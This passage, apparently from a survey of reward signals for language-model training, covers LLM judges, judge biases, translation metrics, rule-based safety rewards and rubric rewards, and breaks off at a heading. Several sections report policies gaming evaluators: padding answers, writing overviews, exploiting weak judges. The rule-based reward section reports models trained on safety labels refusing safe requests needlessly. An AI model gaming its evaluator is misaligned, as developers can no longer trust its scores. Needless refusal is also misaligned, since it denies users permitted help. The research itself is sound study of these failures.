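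If the logits for "Yes" and "No" are 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the probability of "Yes" is 82%. Another answer with a gap of 3.5 gets 97%, so the gap can rank two answers that would both get "Yes" in text. The method takes one pass through the model, but the judge answers without written reasoning unless the developer lets it reason first and reads the gap at the end. The gap measures the judge's confidence, which can be high even when its verdict is wrong.

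Reading logits requires access to the model's token probabilities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges and found that most of their providers did not expose these probabilities. Developers who use such a judge have to work from the judge's written output.

### Judging with and without a reference answer

Yan and colleagues also asked language models to judge the 2,000 VerifyBench answers one at a time. Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time when its instructions included a reference answer, but only 78.9% of the time when they didn't. Accuracy fell by 6 to 19 percentage points for ten other judges. The only judge whose accuracy didn't fall was a model with 1 billion parameters, which did worse than guessing with or without the reference answer.

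A judge that is given a reference answer mainly has to check whether the final answer is equivalent to it. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and the reference is 77, the judge can reject 78 however persuasive the argument for it is. Without the reference, the judge must either solve the problem or estimate from the look of the answer whether it is right.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence that judges often accept wrong answers. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems in a format that suppressed its usual reasoning, so only 21% of its answers were right. When the same model judged these answers without reference answers, it accepted 96% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, only about 28% of the accepted ones were right. Judges from other model families and of larger sizes, up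 to 14 billion parameters, accepted between 48% and 76% of the wrong answers.

The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so a lack of math ability does not explain this. When Zhou had it solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and counted an answer as accepted only if the two matched, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. When it was shown the policy's answer, it evidently assessed how plausible the answer looked. Such a judge is useful because plausible answers are often correct, but a policy trained against it can learn to write wrong answers that look right.

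Stronger judges did better when Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labelled for objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, agreed with the label on 95.6% of the pairs, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o from 2024. This task differs from accepting or rejecting a single answer, because the judge can choose correctly by spotting the worse of the two. Still, the gap suggests that much of the weakness Zhou measured comes from small judges that do not solve the problem themselves.

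Even when judges have a reference answer, their scores depend on more than whether the response matches it. Yan and colleagues found that judges rejected correct answers because several values came in a different order or an expression was not simplified. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges given deliberately false references often relied on their own knowledge instead. This could protect training from occasional mistakes in the references, but it can produce wrong scores when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

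On open-ended tasks, a reference answer is only one of many good answers. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes two ways for a judge to use one. RefEval prompts the judge to treat the reference as an example of the quality and content to look for. RefMatch prompts it to pick the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. This gives the judge a more definite task, but is likely to penalise a good answer that takes a different approach.

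### The case for learned evaluators

The best argument for learned evaluators is that many tasks would otherwise have no training signal. No practical set of rules can determine whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful. A learned score can also distinguish degrees of quality. If two proofs are correct but one is much easier to follow, a checker that gives each a 1 does not train the policy to write the better one.

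Learned evaluators have an advantage even when a reference exists, because answers come in so many forms. Yan and colleagues compared the Math-Verify checker with judges on four types of answer. The best judge on average was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Type of answer | Math-Verify | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% |
| Algebraic expression | 75.6% | 94.8% |
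| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| Free text | 51.6% | 91.4% |

Half of the answers were right, so guessing would be correct about half the time, and the checker did little better than that on the last two types. Math-Verify was not designed for free text, and a developer could write a separate rule for multiple choice. But the judge handled all four types with one set of instructions, and it was more accurate even on numbers, which the checker should handle best.

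The judge's lead shrinks on difficult cases. On 1,000 answers that had split five strong models three to two, Math-Verify scored 76.0%, GPT-4o 72.6% and gpt-oss-120b 87.9%. This selection puts judges at a greater disadvantage than rule-based checkers, because it favors answers that confuse language models.

### Biases and their measured size

A biased evaluator responds to something other than the answer's quality. To isolate this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite it again to remove that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten by a model. They used 100 questions per feature and compared the choices of four reward models and three judges with the majority choice of three people. Norman and colleagues measured position and length effects on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert ratings. Awuni, Achenie and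 colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four older open-weight model families compare answers written by other models from the same families.

| Bias | Measured size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Evaluators preferred the padded version in 60.1% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Length | Correlation between extra length and winning below 0.011 for all 21 judges | Norman and colleagues |
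| Position | Win rate of one slot 0.2 to 19.2 points away from 50%, depending on the judge | Norman and colleagues |
| Position | 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places | Awuni and colleagues |
| Own family | 6.7 points of extra support on average | Awuni and colleagues |
| Flattery | Judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, people about 50% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |

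The two results for length conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation across ordinary answers mixes padding with everything else that makes an answer longer, including useful detail, whereas the rewritten pairs isolate the padding. Norman and colleagues also used newer judges and only one set of instructions, and they warn against concluding that the bias is gone. The bias also varies between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose a complete answer over a truncated copy, so they were not judging by length alone.

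Position bias affects judges that compare two answers. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order of the answers changed. Choosing at random would reverse half, so random noise alone cannot explain the result. The Gemma 2 judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal the bias. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, but its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across such repeats.

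A judge's preference for its own family's answers is easy to mismeasure, because those answers may differ in quality from other families' answers. Awuni and colleagues controlled for this by comparing how much different judges supported the same answers. Each family's answers got more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges, by 7.6 points for Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the rest gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, mostly because the Qwen models wrote better answers.

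Familiarity seems to explain part of this preference. On average, the judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

The effect isn't universal. In a similar comparison, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a lift of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but a drop of 2.8 for Qwen. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. More precise instructions may not remove the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found it even when judges marked objective criteria, and it shifted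 scores on a medical benchmark by up to 10 points.

How much this matters for training depends on which models wrote the answers. Under GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the same policy, so any bonus the judge gives to a whole model family disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score. The bonus remains in preference pairs that mix answers from several models. A judge that favors predictable text could also score two answers from the same policy differently.

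In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, while judges chose them far more often. Each question expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and the flattering answer endorsed it.

The evidence on confident tone shows the direction of reward models' bias more clearly than its size. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes work in which reward models scored plain statements above those with words that strengthen a claim, and gave negative scores to those with words that weaken it. The main effect is therefore a penalty for hedging, which can teach a policy to hide doubt it should express. Jargon can also make an answer sound more authoritative than it is, and the figure for it is firmer. Reward models disagreed with the human majority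 on more than half of the jargon pairs.

### The long record of machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the choice between rules and learned scores well before chat model developers did. Their standard rule was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU is transparent and takes little compute, but it can penalise a synonym as heavily as an antonym, as Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) note in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

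COMET, a learned metric, became a widely used alternative to word-overlap metrics. It is a multilingual language model fine-tuned to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier translations. It reads the source sentence, the translation and, in most versions, a reference. COMET is similar to a reward model, but it is trained on ratings instead of preference pairs. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that learned metrics agree with human raters much better than word-overlap metrics do.

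They also found bad translations that COMET scores too high and BLEU would not. On a scale from 0 to 1, real translations from one commercial system averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, and empty translations averaged between 0.34 and 0.39. When the researchers replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, the average fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, so it was not trained to score them at zero.

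Such gaps matter more when the metric selects the output. Amrhein and Sennrich sampled 100 translations of each sentence and picked the one most similar to all the others according to a chosen metric, which is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In one case, the translation chosen with COMET gave 1980 as the year a musician left a band, but the source gave 1970. With BLEU as the metric, 4.4% of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for an older version of COMET and 16.6% for a newer one. Yet in an earlier test, COMET had mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with altered numbers. It could detect the error in isolation but gave it too little weight against other differences. Retraining on artificial examples of such errors did not fully fix the problem.

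Developers then built preference data from learned metrics. For *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024), Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues asked one professional linguist per language pair to rate five translations of each of 200 sentences. The best combination of metrics picked a translation the linguist had also ranked top for 47% of sentences from English to German and 49% from Chinese to English. A random pick would match at least 20% of the time. The researchers used this combination to create 18,000 preference pairs, each with the highest-scoring of up to six translations as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Pairing the highest with the lowest helps because a metric that often misses the best translation can still tell a good one from a bad one.

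Training on these pairs raised learned scores but had mixed effects on overlap scores. When a 7-billion-parameter model translated out of English, plain DPO raised its score on xCOMET, from the metric family used to build the pairs, from 85.3 to 86.1. Its score on chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell from 52.3 to 49.9. A variant of DPO that also trains the model to imitate the chosen translations raised both scores. Without human ratings of the trained models, the fall in chrF could mean either that the translations were good but worded differently or that they suited the learned metric more than the reader.

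Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this ambiguity in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They use the term metric interference for evaluating a system with the same metric that was used to develop it, or a related one. In one experiment, they trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million, either at random or by one of three learned metrics. The models tended to score best on the metric that had selected their data, or on related metrics. Most metrics, including those based on word overlap, still gave higher scores to models trained on filtered data than to those trained on random data, so the interference mainly obscured which filter was best.

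Interference was stronger in their other experiment, where a metric chose among 20 candidate translations from a 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. COMETKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference, and BLEURT is another learned metric. These are the scores from English to Chinese:

| Method of choosing the translation | COMET | COMETKiwi | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
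|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.2 | 81.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Choice by COMET | 88.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Choice by BLEURT | 87.1 | 81.7 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

A gain of more than one COMET point would normally suggest that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time. Here, it came with a loss of more than three points on each of the two word-overlap metrics. At the sentence level, Pombal and colleagues found that translations chosen by COMET gained almost two COMET points on average even where chrF had not changed. Choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly but less, so checking the result with a related metric would not have exposed the problem. Language model judges showed the same pattern. When Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET and chrF both fell.

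Human ratings confirm that part of the gain was not real. In the field's 2024 competition, a system that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. These experiments cover data filtering and selection, not preference training. Pombal and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker when a metric affects a system through training, but they cite similar findings by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues for a preference-training method.

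Their proposed remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score a system would have received without interference. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence. For the affected system, the prediction replaces the real COMET score. On the 2024 competition data, MintAdjust's agreement with human rankings was 0.8278 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, MintAdjust reached 0.6846 and uncorrected COMET 0.6775. Switching to another learned metric, the usual advice, did no better than keeping COMET. The best of 18 versions of MintAdjust used only reference-based metrics as inputs and reached 0.8656. The researchers compared all 18 on the same test data, so this figure probably overstates what a developer could expect on a new task.

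## Written criteria marked by a model

For open-ended requests, developers can narrow the judge's task by writing criteria for what a good answer should and should not contain. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into a score.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an early and detailed case, deals with when a chatbot should refuse a request, where human preference labels had caused trouble. In one experiment, some labellers who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a habit often requires new labels, and any change in the company's policy can require them too.

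The researchers began with a written policy that sets out which requests the model should fulfil, which it should refuse briefly and which it should decline with sympathy. They broke the policy down into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the answer contains a short apology". Rules then rank answers by which propositions are true of them. If a request calls for a refusal, an answer that refuses without judgmental language ranks highest, one that refuses but lectures the user ranks lower, and one that complies ranks lowest.

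A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The training score adds these estimates to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the probability either that one proposition is true or that the answer belongs to one of five quality classes, such as "ideal". Each $w_i$ is a weight, and each type of request has about 20 weights.

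To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. Whenever one answer should outrank another, the fit minimises a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

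If the perfect refusal scores 1.2 and the lecturing one 0.9, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. Because the loss uses the total score, the fit can give the rules enough weight to outweigh the reward model's score. The rules needed that much weight because the helpfulness score alone did not separate perfect refusals from answers with forbidden content.

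The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to refine the grader's instructions. Larger graders were much more accurate on these answers. The smallest of four models had a mean accuracy of 44%, worse than a coin toss. The next two reached 68% and 75%, and the largest, about the size of GPT-4, reached 94%.

Team members then compared three trained models without knowing which model wrote each answer. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

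| Training signal | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The gap between 97.1 and 91.7 comes entirely from needless refusals, since the model trained on human labels was the safest of the three. An earlier version of that model refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts in its data included a needless refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to repair the data before using it as a baseline. A written rule avoids this problem because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

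The F1 score also understates how much the rules helped, because the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, scored only 1.3 points lower. The difference was larger on prompts from real conversations that a filter had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a safety filter from Meta, passed 86% of the helpfulness-only model's answers and 95% of those from the model trained with rules.

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The researchers expected the method to work best where desired behaviour divides into rules that are easy to judge, and to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay.

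### From one policy to a rubric for each prompt

OpenAI's rules apply to every request of a given type. Later projects use separate criteria for each prompt, which makes the method usable for almost any subject. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Training needs more rubrics than clinicians have time to write, so models write most of them.

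Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave OpenAI models a question and a reference answer and asked for a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated several answers of varying quality and had a model list the ways they could fail. They compared this with asking for a checklist directly from the prompt. Policies trained on the failure lists did better on two of three instruction-following benchmarks and about equally well on the third.

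Useful criteria are hard to write. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) points out that a rubric that takes the request "improve my Spanish" literally rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. The paper's rubric writers read several answers and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. They also don't follow the usual advice that each criterion should test a single thing, because splitting criteria too finely weakens the signal. Instead, they stop at the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

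Rubrics can be useful even where a checker exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns a mark $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the score as

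$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns a criterion's full weight by meeting it. If the criterion describes a fault and so has a negative weight, an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. The resulting score is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a hand scalded by tea, and three answers receive these marks:

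| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends butter or ice | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Answer A earns 5 and 3 for the first two criteria and another 3 for not recommending butter or ice. Answer B meets every positive criterion but loses those last 3 points. If the three answers form a GRPO group, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Answer B's score equals the group's average, so training does not discourage it, even though it tells the user to put butter or ice on a burn.

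HealthBench instead subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the total of the positive weights, which gives 0.89, 0.67 and 0.44. For any one prompt, these scores are a shifted and rescaled version of the first formula's, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

The sign of a criterion's weight is easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues print a sample medical rubric in which the criterion weighted −1 describes a fault (failing to mention a risk), and a sample science rubric in which it describes avoiding one. A program that applied the formula literally to the science rubric would penalise good answers. For the training runs with fixed weights, the researchers report phrasing such criteria positively and giving them a weight of 0.9.

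Gunjal and colleagues call this kind of weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that separate marks can miss how criteria depend on one another, while a single rating makes it harder to trace the score to particular criteria.

### The case for rubrics and checklists

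Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. Their best variant used implicit aggregation. Its relative gains over training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric were 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, and up to 31% on HealthBench.

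The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence than the smaller gain on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, which creates a risk of metric interference that multiple-choice answers largely avoid.

A second experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, helps to show where the improvement comes from:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
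| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone improved results about as much as a rubric written without one. Turning the reference into a rubric added about four more points, giving a result comparable to that from human-written rubrics. In a further test, removing all the negative criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written negative criteria were too generic to catch the policy's faults.

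Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists to build preference pairs for DPO. They collected 130,000 instructions from real conversations and sampled two answers to each prompt from the policy. A judge with 72 billion parameters scored every checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When a program could test an item exactly, such as whether a certain word appears, they averaged the program's result with the judge's. They kept the 40% of pairs whose two answers differed most on at least one item.

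Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks after this training. On FollowBench, the share of prompts on which it satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. When the same large judge scored answers without a checklist, that share fell to 70.3%, so the gain came from the checklist and its programs. Scoring took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

The paper's title is broader than its results. Training with Skywork, a scalar reward model, produced a much better policy on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, where it won 44.8% of comparisons against 36.2% for checklists. Skywork was also slightly ahead on another general benchmark. Checklists did better on instructions with many specific constraints, as expected from a method that turns each constraint into an item. Skywork also beat checklists by wide margins on RewardBench, which tests whether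 an evaluator picks the better of two answers, but this static accuracy did not predict the training results well.

Even in these early experiments, the policy sometimes gamed the checklist by writing a general overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

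### Testing rubric scores against stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied how longer training on rubric scores affects a policy. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt came with a model-written rubric from the RubricHub collection.

For each subject, the researchers ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

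This design separates two causes of a misleading score. If the training judge and the panel disagree while using the same rubric, the training judge may be the cause. If judges with the rubric prefer the trained policy and judges without it prefer the original model, the rubric may omit something important.

The panel is a useful check but not a gold standard. Mahmoud and colleagues scored its members' agreement with human experts on a scale from 0 to 100 that weighs met and unmet criteria equally. The members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored about 80, so it was as close to the experts as the panel was. The panel's main advantage is that its three models are unlikely to share all of the training judge's mistakes.

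### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

With the weak judge, the training score climbed throughout while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy did improve, but the later rise in its training score did not reflect further improvement. HealthBench scores also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The run with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

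Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three panel members rejected it. Language models then described and sorted the reasons. The examples in this table apply the three categories to the scalded hand:

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for cooling and for removing rings, and the answer mentions only cooling |
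| The judge treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks why ice is harmful, and the answer only says to avoid it |
| The judge matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for running water, and the answer recommends a damp cloth |

The most common error was marking a compound criterion as met when only some of its parts were, even though the judge's instructions clearly required every part to be met. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of different mistakes were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned to exploit the weak judge in much the same way.

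All three errors reward answers that come close to a criterion. A policy can often get close by mentioning the right subject, which is easier than making the correct claim about it. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this during training with an exploitation rate (the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects) and a self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge.

### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

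The strong judge mostly applied the rubrics as the panel did, but the policy trained with it still got worse in important ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

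The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone, fell more with the weak judge than with the strong one, by 2.26 points compared with 0.95 in medicine and 1.65 compared with 0.31 in science.

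The 78.4% figure depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. The instructions told the judges to rate conciseness and relevance separately, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These standards are reasonable, but they put long answers at a disadvantage. In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one trained policy beat the original model on 20.7% of medical prompts under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and on 88.6% under a different set.

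Criteria written by doctors give firmer evidence of harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and testing it on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed rubric for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians. The physicians' criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A language model marked these answers too, but not the one that supplied the training score.

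### Why rubric training favours adding material

Most rubric criteria reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics, and found that 90.2% of the total weight went to content that should be present and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. The facts an answer should mention are easy to list, but nobody can list every way it could be wrong, too long or irrelevant. Under the scalded-hand rubric, for example, an answer can add ten paragraphs on the anatomy of skin, half of them false, without losing any points.

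The changes during training fit this explanation. The policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria for including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria for avoiding something. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can satisfy with a stock sentence. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false didn't rise, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

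Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. Longer answers, more false claims and a higher rubric score occurred together, but this does not prove that the balance of the criteria caused the decline. They also ran each configuration only once. They suggest testing the cause directly by changing the weights or adding negative criteria.

Ryu and colleagues later tried both on the same medical prompts, with a different training judge. GPT-5.4, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, compared each trained policy with the original model:

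| Training score | Win rate against the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric with larger weights on things to avoid | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric with two general criteria, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric combined with a check of every sentence | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Reweighting barely helped, so how weight is divided among the kinds of criteria can't be the whole explanation. A heavier penalty still applies only to the faults the rubric lists. In the last method, a judge checks whether each sentence is correct and helps meet a criterion. The training score is the harmonic mean of the share of sentences that pass and the ordinary rubric score, so padding lowers the score even if no criterion mentions it. This supports the view that the rubrics were incomplete, although the sentence check also rewards the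 brevity and accuracy that the judge's instructions favoured.

When marks are combined in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

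The researchers then trained on the same criteria, worded identically, but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Training the policy to write answers 42% shorter, while still summing the criteria as before, raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone does not explain the loss. No version of the rubric reward restored the original score of 54.1.

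Other repairs change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubrics before training and cites stress tests of generated rubrics against adversarial answers to impossible tasks.

Medicine may be an unusually bad case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extends the comparison to other subjects. Scores on criteria kept out of training fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained policy's writing to the original model's. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

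## Choosing and combining signals, and building preference pairs

Training on rubrics made medical answers worse and creative writing better, so no single evaluator suits every task. Developers have to choose an evaluator for each kind of prompt, and many combine two or more.

### Five questions about the task

The choice of signal depends first on whether the prompts have reference answers, which can matter more than the size of the judge. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B judged 81.1% of answers correctly when it had a reference, while the much larger Qwen3-32B judged 78.9% correctly without one. Collecting references, or dropping prompts that lack them, may therefore help more than using a larger judge.

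If references exist, a program can usually compare them with the answers when these are numbers or short formulas. For code, it can run tests. Free text needs a judge. Many prompts need both a program and a judge. If a prompt asks for a cover letter of under 200 words, a program can check the length, but several other requirements need a judge.

Quality often has several dimensions, such as accuracy, tone and length. Scoring each one separately shows where an answer failed, but the developer must then decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, clear prose should not make up for a wrong dose of medicine, so the developer should require a correct dose rather than adding its score to the others.

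The compute needed for each evaluator call matters most in online training. A developer scores a DPO dataset only once, so they can use a larger judge. Small judges may be good enough when they have reference answers. Yan and colleagues measured 92.0% accuracy for Qwen3-4B and 94.0% for Qwen3-8B, not far below Qwen3-32B.

The last question is which error is worse, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared evaluators on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check:

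| Evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, as packaged in the verl library | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify, original library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Judge fine-tuned to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Raising the reward model's threshold reduces false acceptances, but even at 7 it accepts many more wrong answers than the best checker and fewer right ones. The low threshold accepts nearly all the right answers, but if only one in eight of the policy's answers is right, just 22% of the answers it accepts are right. Missed right answers mostly slow training, while a repeatable false acceptance can redirect it, so a strict checker is the safer starting point wherever one exists.

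### The reasons developers give

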